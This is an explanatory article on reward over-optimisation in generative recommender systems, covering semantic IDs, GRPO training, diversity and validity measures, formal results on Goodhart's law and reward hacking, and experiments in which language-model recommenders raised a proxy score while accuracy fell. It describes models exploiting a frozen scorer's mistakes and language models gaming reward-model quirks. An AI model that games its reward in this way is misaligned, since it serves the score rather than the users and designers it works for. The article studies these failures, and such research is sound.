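# Reward over-optimisation in ranking models: how proxy rewards can cost diversity, output quality and valid output

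## How ranking models are trained and measured

A ranking model puts items in order for a particular person or query. Search engines use ranking models to order web pages, shops use them to order products, and video apps use them to choose the next clip. A recommender system is a ranking model, or a chain of them, that works from a user's past behaviour instead of a typed query. The catalogue may hold thousands or billions of items, but the screen has room for perhaps ten, so the model has to leave most of them out.

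Nobody can write a formula for what a user wants, so engineers train ranking models on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as whether the model recovered the item the user bought next, how long people watched, or the score a second model gives the suggestion. Many teams now raise this reward by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method is very good at raising scores, but training can continue past the point where a higher score helps users. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it can harm properties that the score leaves out, such as the range of items shown or whether the recommended item exists.

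### Scoring items and writing them out

For about a decade, the standard recommender encoded a user's history as a vector (a list of numbers), stored another vector for every item in a table, and ranked items by how well their vectors matched the user's. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) calls this design discriminative. Large companies run several models in sequence. A fast one retrieves hundreds or thousands of candidates, and slower, more accurate ones rank them. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes such a cascade and the single model that had replaced it for about a quarter of requests in the main feeds of the company's apps.

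That single model is a generative recommender. It writes out the name of the next item token by token, much as a chatbot writes a sentence, instead of looking up a score for each candidate. If the names were arbitrary serial numbers, a billion items would need a vocabulary of a billion tokens, and nothing the model learned about one item would carry over to similar ones. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) proposed using semantic IDs instead, which are short sequences of code tokens derived from each item's content.

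To build an item's ID, the system uses a text encoder to turn the item's title and description into a vector. It compares that vector with a codebook of, say, 256 reference vectors and uses the number of the nearest one as the first code. It then subtracts that reference vector and repeats the process on the remainder with a second codebook, and so on. The codes therefore run from coarse to fine. An item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32), because the first two IDs share more of their initial codes. If two items get the same codes, an extra token at the end distinguishes them.

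*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version of the whole pipeline, uses three codebooks of 256 entries each, which allows 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different IDs. This is enough for hundreds of millions of products, as the paper claims, only if many products share an ID. The public datasets in most experiments hold between 3,000 and 20,000 items, so nearly every possible ID matches no item. A generative recommender can therefore recommend a product that does not exist, which older recommenders cannot do.

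Constrained decoding prevents a model from naming items that don't exist. At each step, the program finds the tokens that could continue the name of a real item and reduces the probability of all others to nearly zero. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a model that writes product titles instead of codes.

Encoding items as semantic IDs loses some information. In *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026), alternative descriptions of an item changed 38.4% of the exact IDs, but the new description still retrieved the right item first in 99.57% of controlled cases. Different codes are therefore weak evidence of different meanings, which is a problem for any reward that counts matching codes.

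A generative recommender still gives every item a score, which is the probability of generating that item's full ID. To get a list of ten, engineers usually run a beam search, which keeps the most probable partial IDs at each step and extends only those. The finished IDs are all different, so the list has no repeats.

### Imitation, then reinforcement

Training starts with imitation of logged user behaviour. The designers cut each history at some point and train the model to give high probability to the item that came next. This produces the supervised starting model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that no item is labelled as wrong at this stage, and that training only raises the probability of the items users chose.

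Reinforcement learning follows. Chen and colleagues describe the two-stage recipe as standard practice and list systems at Taobao, Tmall, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou that add reinforcement learning or a close relative of it. The commonest algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. For one user's history the model samples a group of outputs (the rollout), a program gives each a reward, and each output receives an advantage:

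advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a user has bought walking boots and a rucksack, and the next item in the log is a tent. The model samples a stove, a tent, a sleeping bag and a lamp. An exact-match reward gives 1 for the logged item and 0 for anything else, so the four rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their (population) standard deviation is 0.433. The tent's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then changes the model's weights to raise or lower the log-probability of each output in proportion to its advantage. This makes the tent more probable for users with such a history and the other three items less probable.

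The sleeping bag may have been an excellent suggestion. The log records the one item the user bought but not the others they would have welcomed, so the reward gives a good suggestion the user didn't buy the same score as an absurd one.

If no sample hits, all four rewards are 0, so every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero (programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The model learns nothing from that group. This is common. When Chen and colleagues began reinforcement learning with groups of sixteen, the group contained the logged item for only 11% to 42% of training prompts across five datasets. A single hit among sixteen has a large effect, with an advantage of +3.87 compared with −0.26 for each miss.

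Most implementations penalise KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model, often the supervised starting model. The penalty's weight is usually small. Chen and colleagues found a weight of 0.001 in the published semantic-ID systems that keep the penalty.

### What the reward pays for

The exact-match reward is hard to exploit because only the logged item earns it, but it does little to distinguish one wrong item from another. One common addition is a rank-aware penalty, which is larger for wrong items that the model considered more probable. Tan and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both give the wrong item in position ρ of the model's own ranking a weight of 1/log(ρ + 1), then scale the weights so that the penalties in a group add up to −1. Suppose the tent is the logged item, and the model ranked the stove first, the tent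 second, the sleeping bag third and the lamp fourth. The penalties are −0.52 for the stove, −0.26 for the sleeping bag and −0.22 for the lamp. The GRPO formula then gives advantages of +1.70 for the tent, −0.88 for the stove and −0.44 for the sleeping bag.

Rewards can also give partial credit. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a recommendation benchmark, uses a prefix-match reward, which is the share of the target ID's prefixes that the generated ID reproduces. If the target is (10, 21, 35), the output (10, 21, 40) scores 2/3 and (10, 23, 32) scores 1/3. A semantic reward measures how close the generated item is in meaning to the logged one, usually as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Under either reward, the sleeping bag could get partial credit for being related to the tent.

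A behaviour-based reward adds up what users did with an item, rather than checking whether it was the next item in their history. *KuaiRecV2* uses a weighted sum of long views, likes, forwards, comments, searches and visits to a creator's profile, with expressions of dislike counted negatively. Someone has to choose the weights, and different weights produce a different proxy reward.

The collaborative reward is the score that a conventional recommender, trained on user-item histories and then frozen, gives each item the generative model proposes. Tan and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both take this score from SASRec, a widely used model of the older kind that works by comparison. Every sample gets a graded, personal score, so the generative model can still learn from a group without a hit. But the score doesn't depend on what the user actually chose next, and the generative model can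 learn to exploit the frozen model's mistakes.

When a system also produces text, such as an explanation of its suggestion, the reward can come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements of quality. This reward is also a proxy. Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model at best correlates with what users get out of the system.

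### Accuracy

Researchers test a recommender offline by hiding part of the log. In the leave-one-out arrangement, each user's last item serves as the test target, the one before it helps to tune the model, and everything earlier goes into training. The model sees the history and produces a ranked list, and the researchers look for the held-out item in it. Write rank(u) for the position of user u's held-out item. The hit rate is then

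HR@K = (number of test users with rank(u) ≤ K) / (number of test users)

With one held-out item per user this equals recall at K, and some papers use that name. NDCG@K, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit for a hit near the top. With one held-out item it reduces to

NDCG@K = average over test users of 1 / log₂(rank(u) + 1), counting 0 where rank(u) > K

A hit in first place earns 1, in second place 0.63, in third place 0.5, and in tenth place 0.29.

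The choice of K matters because ranking models' results are used in different ways. Papers mostly report K of 10 or less, which suits a model whose top results are shown directly to users. But all the deployed systems for which Chen and colleagues list a number of candidates generate at least 100 per request, and two of them generate at least 1,000, for a later model to choose from. HR@10 cannot show whether the lower part of such a list has become worse.

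Both measures are also limited by the log, which records only what users chose. A user who bought one tent might have been happier with another, but an offline test would count the better tent as a miss. Hit rate is therefore also a proxy for user satisfaction, though a closer one than another model's score.

### Diversity

Ranking models with the same accuracy can still differ in many ways. For example, suppose a catalogue has six items, A to F, and four users have the held-out items A, B, C and D respectively. Two models each show every user a list of two items.

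| User | Held-out item | Model 1 shows | Model 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | A, C |
| 2 | B | A, B | C, D |
| 3 | C | A, B | C, E |
| 4 | D | A, B | F, B |

Model 1 hits for users 1 and 2, model 2 for users 1 and 3. Both have an HR@2 of 0.5. (NDCG@2 does separate them, at 0.41 and 0.50, but only because one of model 1's hits sits in second place. It would not notice that model 1 ignores the user entirely.)

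Catalogue diversity is how widely all users' recommendations, taken together, spread over the catalogue. Researchers measure it in several ways. One is coverage, the share of catalogue items that appear in at least one list, which is 2/6 for model 1 and 6/6 for model 2. Another is the number of distinct items ranked first, which is 1 for model 1 and 3 for model 2 (A, C and F).

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the appearances fall. Count how often each of the n items appears, sort the counts from smallest to largest as e(1) to e(n), and compute

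Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) · e(i) / (n · Σ e(i))

A Gini coefficient of 0 means every item appears equally often, and values near 1 mean a few items account for nearly all appearances. With six items, Model 1 shows A and B four times each and the other four never, which gives 0.67. Model 2 shows C three times and the other five once each, which gives 0.21.

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure collapse, a large fall in catalogue diversity during training, as a drop of 30% or more in the number of distinct first-ranked items compared with the supervised starting model. The threshold is a convention, and the starting model is a reference point rather than an ideal. High diversity alone is weak evidence of a good model, because a model that recommended at random would soon cover the whole catalogue but satisfy very few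 users. Diversity figures therefore need to be read alongside accuracy figures for the same users.

List diversity is usually measured as the average dissimilarity over all pairs of items in a single user's list. Dissimilarity can be based on the items' categories or the distance between their vectors. Suppose that A, C, D and E are kitchen goods and B and F are garden tools, and that a pair counts as 1 if the categories differ and 0 if they match. Every list from model 1 pairs a kitchen item with a garden tool and scores 1, while every list from model 2 contains items from only one category and scores 0. Model 1 therefore has the best list diversity even though it has the worst catalogue diversity.

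Rollout diversity measures how varied the outputs sampled for one user are during training, rather than the variety users see. It is the number of unique items in that group of outputs divided by the size of the group. If a group of four contains the tent twice, the stove and the lamp, its rollout diversity is 3/4. Tan and colleagues track it because repeated samples waste computation and give the model fewer wrong answers to learn from. With beam search, rollout diversity is always 1 because every beam in a group is distinct. However, different users may still get the same set of items. In Li and colleagues' experiments, catalogue diversity collapsed even though every group consisted of distinct beams.

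The three kinds of diversity can move in different directions, so a report of "improved diversity" means little unless it specifies which kind. Even measures of the same kind can move in opposite directions. For one of the language models that Li and colleagues trained on a collaborative reward, coverage of the top ten rose from 0.29 to 0.34 while the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 841 to 648.

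### Validity

The validity rate is the share of outputs that a system can use as intended. A semantic-ID model's output is valid if the ID matches a real catalogue item. If a model must return a list in a fixed format, its output is valid if a program can parse the list. When Rajput and colleagues decoded without constraints, roughly 0.3% to 6% of the IDs in their top-20 lists were invalid. Restricting decoding to catalogue items guarantees a validity rate of 100%, so the rate no longer measures what the model has learned. Valid IDs can still be poor recommendations, as in the example above, where Model 1's outputs are all valid.

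### When the score and the aim come apart

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended outcome. Lambert mentions language models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. A recommender might similarly find an item that the scoring model rates highly for every user and recommend it to all of them.

In over-optimisation, the proxy and the true aim typically rise together at first, then the true aim levels off or declines while the proxy keeps rising. Stopping training earlier would have given a better model. Other bad rewards mislead from the first step, so telling the cases apart requires measurements during training as well as at the end.

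In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote it in a later wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting because in both, the training curve looks healthy while another curve gets worse. Lambert separates them by what the two curves measure. In overfitting, they measure the same thing on different data, and they diverge because the model has memorised its training examples, so its score rises on those and falls on new ones. In over-optimisation, the model becomes better at earning the proxy reward, even on new examples, but the proxy doesn't accurately measure what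 the model was meant to achieve.

Computing the proxy reward on users the model has never seen can help distinguish overfitting from reward over-optimisation in a recommender. If a collaborative reward rises on the training users but falls on the new ones, the model has overfitted, and more data or earlier stopping may help. If the reward also rises on the new users while their hit rate or the coverage of the catalogue falls, more data of the same kind will not fix the problem, because the fault is in what the reward measures.

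## What theory predicts when a reward leaves something out

Goodhart's law was an informal saying among economists for about forty years. Since 2018, researchers have expressed it in definitions, theorems and fitted curves. Most of them were thinking of robots or chatbots, and only some of their assumptions hold for recommenders.

### General results on omission

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the failures by mechanism. Their own examples concern wind speeds, exam scores and dead cobras, but all four mechanisms have counterparts in ranking:

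- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. The film with the highest predicted rating out of a thousand is probably good, and probably also overrated.
- Extremal: hard selection leads into territory where the old relationship no longer holds. Watch time might track enjoyment up to an hour a day and have nothing to do with it at nine hours.
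- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Autoplay increases the number of videos started without improving any of them.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the metric for their own ends, as when video makers write misleading titles because the ranking rewards clicks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world in which people care about several attributes, the reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, and score higher.

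Their worked example is a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that nothing can fall below 0. Training raises the rewarded pair and lowers the other two until all four equal 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. The reward can still rise, so training continues until the rewarded pair reach 7.07 each and the other two fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

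The same paper has a more alarming theorem, which gives conditions under which any incomplete reward eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. It requires an omitted attribute that can fall very far. Catalogue diversity can't, because at worst everyone sees the same list. The milder result also depends on a trade-off between the rewarded and omitted attributes. Ten slots on a screen force a choice between similar and dissimilar items, but accuracy and catalogue diversity rise together if a model gets better at telling users apart and so shows them different things.

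*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward can rarely be simpler than the real goal without sometimes contradicting it. The paper calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing outputs) such that the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. In its example, a robot can clean any of three rooms that matter equally to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

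That example has only eight policies. Once policies can include random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank all policies identically. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. The two rewards are therefore like tilted planes over the same ground, and unless the planes tilt in the same direction, some step goes up on one and down on the other.

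A recommender that samples its outputs has such a policy, so practically every recommendation reward is hackable in this sense, and calling a reward hackable does little to distinguish good rewards from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since it requires only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make that change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more practical definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For a recommender, the natural reference is the supervised starting model.

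### The shape of over-optimisation

None of these theorems gives the point at which more training starts to hurt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores gold. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

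They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting model's level:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

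Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had only the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A larger limitation is that the gold scores came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model rather than from people. The curves therefore show how one reward model's scores diverge from another's, and people's ratings might have started to fall sooner or later than the gold scores did.

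Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of regressional Goodhart alone. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy brings, on average, Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)) points of the goal, or half a point when the variances are equal. The goal would then rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. Their measured curves did turn down, so some other mechanism must have been involved.

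*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Every policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a wall, then turns and follows the wall. After a turn, training may move away from the true goal.

With one user and three items, the solid is a triangle. Each corner means always recommending one item, and the points in between are mixtures. Suppose the proxy values of the items are 1, 0.9 and 0, while their true values to the user are 0.4, 1 and 0. The proxy value is correct for the third item, but the other two are in the wrong order. A model that starts by recommending each item a third of the time has a true value of 0.47. Training first eliminates the third item, which brings the recommendations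 to about 53% and 47% for the other two and raises the true value to 0.68. After that, the proxy can rise only if the model recommends the first item more often and the second less, so the true value falls, reaching 0.40 when the proxy is at its maximum.

If designers can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues' method stops training before the true reward begins to fall. However, it sometimes stops while training is still improving the true reward, and a team building a recommender is unlikely to know the upper limit.

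The rise and fall does not always happen. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments such as grids and trees with randomly generated rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite another experiment in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Neither figure is an estimate for recommenders, but many imperfect rewards did no harm in both studies.

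### When a penalty is not enough

Whether the usual KL penalty prevents over-optimisation depends on how often the proxy has extremely large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, only a weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top scores are mostly error, and among them higher scores go with lower true values.

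*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same distinction to the KL penalty. If large errors are rare enough (a light tail), relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true value. If the tail is heavy, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model.

For example, suppose the starting model produces some absurd output once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 100 to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because the probabilities of the other outputs barely change. A KL penalty of ordinary size would not prevent this. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined were consistent with light tails, so they present this as a risk for future rewards.

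An exact-match reward is always 0 or 1, so it has no tail, and a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. The catastrophic case is more plausible for a reward that adds up views or minutes, where a few items can have thousands of times the usual total. Many of these proofs also assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption, which is useful for recommendation because a scoring model's errors there probably depend on how popular an item already is.

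### What the hit rate cannot see

A recommender can lose diversity without any extreme errors. In fact it can do so with a reward that has no errors at all.

Let p(i) be the probability that item i is a particular user's held-out item. Only one item can be the held-out one, so the chances for different items never overlap and simply add up:

expected HR@K for one user = sum of p(i) over the K items in the list

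The best list therefore contains the K items with the highest p(i). The sum does not depend on whether those items resemble each other or on what other users see.

The first case is similarity within a list. A list has two slots, and the user wants an item of type A with probability 0.6 or type B with probability 0.4. Each item of the wanted type satisfies the user with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and items of the other type never do.

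| List | Expected number of satisfying items | Chance that at least one satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Two A items | 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.60 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45 |
| One A and one B | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

Two A items produce more hits, but the mixed list leaves fewer users without one. A second A item often adds nothing, because the user wanted B or because the first A item was already good enough.

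An offline test would choose the list of two A items over the mixed list. Suppose the catalogue contains two items of each type, and the log records one item per user, picked at random from those that would have satisfied them. The quarter of users who like nothing leave no record. Among the rest, 60% wanted A, and the list of two A items always contains their logged item, so its HR@2 is 0.60. The mixed list contains the logged item half the time for either type of user, so its HR@2 is 0.50. The test reproduces the left-hand column of the table, although the right-hand column may be closer to what the business wants.

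The conflict doesn't always arise. If each item satisfied its user with a probability below one third, two A items would be better on both counts, because the first would fail often enough to make a second worthwhile. Purchase rates in shops are usually far lower than a third, but lists are also longer than two items, so the conflict can return further down the list. At a satisfaction probability of 0.1, the first four slots should go to A items and the fifth to a B item. Maximising the hit rate would instead keep adding A items until the catalogue ran out of them.

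Recommendations can become concentrated across users in a similar way. Suppose each user has an 11% chance of buying the same bestseller next and a 10% chance of buying a personal favourite, which is different for every user. The recommender that maximises HR@1 ranks the bestseller first for everyone, which makes it one percentage point more accurate than recommending the favourites. If the favourites had a 12% chance instead, maximising HR@1 would give every user a different item. HR@1 doesn't measure catalogue diversity, so optimising it better can widen the range of recommendations as easily as narrow it.

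### Why maximising a reward narrows the output

For a given user, let π(i) be the probability that the model recommends item i, and r(i) the expected reward for recommending it. The average reward is the sum of π(i) × r(i) over all items, which is linear in the probabilities. Shifting a fixed amount of probability from a lower-reward item to a higher-reward one therefore raises the average by the same amount, however much has already been shifted. Unless several items tie for the highest expected reward, the optimal policy is deterministic and always recommends the item with the highest expected reward.

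Imitating users' choices and maximising reward have different optima. Suppose that among users with the same history, 40% next bought a tent, 35% a stove and 25% a lamp. A model that imitates these purchases perfectly recommends the three items in those proportions and gets an average exact-match reward of 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. A model that always recommends the tent gets 0.40. Moving from supervised training to reinforcement learning therefore favours less varied samples, even when the reward measures what it is meant to and the log is accurate.

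A KL penalty softens this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the standard objective: maximise the average reward minus a weight times the KL divergence from a reference policy. They explain that the penalty discourages the model from drifting far away and exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Call the weight β (no relation to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). Setting the derivative with respect to each π(i) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

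π(i) = π_ref(i) × exp(r(i)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total 1. Take three items with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and β = 0.1. The products are 0.5 × e⁶ = 201.7, 0.3 × e⁵ = 44.5 and 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.9. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The average reward has risen only from 0.53 to 0.57, while the third item has lost nearly four fifths of its probability.

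Each item's odds against another change by a factor of exp(difference/β), where the difference is between their rewards. For neighbouring items here, that factor is e, or about 2.7. With β = 1, the probabilities would be 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, hardly different from the reference. With β = 0.01, the first item's probability would be more than 99.99%. Items with equal rewards keep their original odds against each other at any β.

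However, a narrower probability distribution doesn't necessarily change what users see. In this example, training leaves the three items in the same order, so a system that ranks items by probability would show the same list. Training changes the list only if the reward favours items that the reference model ranks lower, and does so strongly enough to change the order. With the rewards reversed to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the order reverses. For catalogue diversity to collapse, the reward must also move the same items up the list for many users. The experiments with collaborative rewards test whether this happens and whether stronger penalties help.

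### What GRPO maximises

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so it does not quite maximise the average reward. In *Objective Shaping with Hard Negatives*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out that with an exact-match reward it maximises AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

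Their derivation starts from the chance p that a sampled output is the logged item. In a large group, rewards of 0 and 1 have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). A hit therefore has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a miss −√(p/(1 − p)). Hits make up a share p of the samples and misses a share 1 − p, and multiplying each share by its advantage gives √(p(1 − p)) for the hits and the same amount, with a minus sign, for the misses. So the objective is

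√(p(1 − p)) × (average score of hits − average score of misses)

averaged over users, where an output's score rises with the probability that the model gives it. Training raises right items relative to wrong ones in pairs, which is how one would increase AUC.

The proof assumes random sampling and large groups, and it leaves out the KL penalty. The formula is exact under those conditions, but it corresponds only loosely to AUC. Strict AUC uses wrong items drawn evenly from the whole catalogue, while a model that samples its own outputs mostly draws wrong items to which it already assigns high probability.

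The formula also includes an effect that works against narrowing. Compared with plain average reward, GRPO multiplies the pull towards the logged item by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, so rarely produced items get a larger boost. In groups of sixteen, the multiplier for rare items is closer to 4. The theory doesn't establish whether this effect outweighs the narrowing in practice.

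AUC is a poor measure of the top of a list because it counts every wrong item equally. In a catalogue with 10,000 wrong items, suppose one model ranks two users' held-out items 1st and 2,001st, and another ranks both 501st. The second model has the higher AUC, 0.95 against 0.90, but its HR@10 is 0, while the first model's is 0.5.

Using beam search to collect the wrong answers reduces the problem, because the logged item is then compared only with wrong items near the top of the model's ranking. Shi and colleagues show that this shifts the objective to a partial AUC, which leaves out the easy comparisons with lower-ranked items. This explains why several teams had found that beam search trained better recommenders than random sampling.

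They then extend this with windowed partial AUC, which compares the right item only with wrong items in a chosen band of ranks. With a single held-out item, the band can be narrowed to one competitor, the item ranked Kth among the wrong items. The held-out item is in the top K exactly when it ranks above that competitor, so windowed partial AUC then equals recall at K. Their training method gives more weight to sampled wrong items near the chosen rank. On Amazon toy purchases, it achieved a recall at 3 of 0.0761, compared with 0.0709 for Tan and colleagues' method. The best window also moved down the ranking as K grew, as the theory implies. Its best starting position was 0 or 1 for recall at 1, depending on the dataset, and 4 or 6 for recall at 5.

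This is progress on accuracy. But a reward that matched recall at K perfectly would also leave out everything that recall at K leaves out, and would still score two A items higher than one of each.

### Accurate recommendations that bore people

All of these calculations treat a user's tastes as fixed. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto dropped that assumption in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). Knight's summary, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026), describes a model in which listeners enjoy a style more as they hear more of it, then less as they get sick of it. Low engagement can therefore mean that the music is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it yet.

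Knight considers two kinds of platform. The first understands how familiarity works but plans only for the short term. It tests an unfamiliar style for a few weeks, sees little engagement and drops it, although the listener might have come to love it over several years. The second takes engagement as a direct sign of quality and doesn't realise that its past recommendations shaped that engagement. Its beliefs settle into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way. For example, its prediction that listeners will tire of a song is correct because it has played the song too often.

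*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the mistaken platform's rate of exploration eventually drops to zero. The platform can also end up alternating between a good item that the user is tired of and a mediocre one, without detecting that a rest would restore the good item's appeal. Knight checked the mathematics with simulations of 1,000 trials. Listeners' long-run welfare followed an inverted U as prediction errors increased. Moderate errors helped by resting favourites and introducing unfamiliar styles, while large errors only lost information.

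This problem is harder to detect than a fall in hit rate. The platform's log records choices among items that the platform itself selected, so the boring recommender would score well in an offline test on that log. As Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, a platform could add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes, so the model isn't a case for inaccuracy as such. The study contains no data from real subscribers, and its conclusions depend on the assumed shape of the familiarity curve and on tastes changing more slowly than platforms measure them.

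*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender moved plays from a small number of superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, and engagement rose. The paper's explanation is that a weak recommender falls back on popularity when it has little data about someone, while a better one gets more out of the same data. This is the reverse of the bestseller example, because personal favourites overtake the bestseller as the model learns to recognise them. The result counts against any general rule that accuracy narrows consumption, but it doesn't refute Knight, whose concern is whether each user grows tired of a style over years.

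### How much optimisation is too much

Each of these results depends on a number that the theory does not supply. Gao and colleagues' formulas locate the peak once α and β are known, but estimating them requires a gold score, and recommenders have no agreed gold score. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the reward and what users want. The penalised optimum depends on the gaps between rewards relative to the strength of the penalty, and it describes the end point of training run to completion. Shi and colleagues trained for only two passes over the data, which may be far from that point.

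A reward that leaves out diversity may do no harm if the items it scores highest differ from user to user, or if training stops early enough. Finding out whether a particular reward does harm requires training a recommender on it and counting what the recommender shows.

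## Experiments with rewards taken from another model's scores

A recommender rewarded with a second model's scores can learn even when none of its samples is the logged item. Researchers have used older recommenders, text encoders and networks trained to judge whole baskets of goods as the second model, with results ranging from halved accuracy to a modest improvement over an exact-match reward.

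### Rising scores and falling accuracy

Tan and colleagues compared four rewards on Amazon purchases of industrial and scientific supplies (3,685 products) and of toys (11,251 products). The recommender was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, which generated product titles. The collaborative reward came from SASRec, and the semantic reward came from an OpenAI text encoder.

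| Reward | HR@10, industrial | HR@10, toys |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match plus rank-aware penalty | 0.1707 | 0.1125 |
| Exact match | 0.1705 | 0.1086 |
| Collaborative | 0.0889 | 0.0437 |
| Semantic | 0.0587 | 0.0556 |

On both datasets, the models over-optimised the collaborative and semantic rewards, which kept rising during training while recommendation quality, measured by NDCG@10, fell.

SASRec was more accurate than the models trained on its scores, with an HR@10 of 0.1088 on the industrial data and 0.0581 on toys. Copying its rankings would therefore have worked better than maximising its scores, so a weak scorer can't fully explain the result.

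With the semantic reward, lengthening the list from five items to ten raised the hit rate on the industrial data by only 0.0018, compared with 0.0262 under exact match. The lists may have been full of near-copies of one product, which would all score well on similarity, but the paper doesn't report list diversity.

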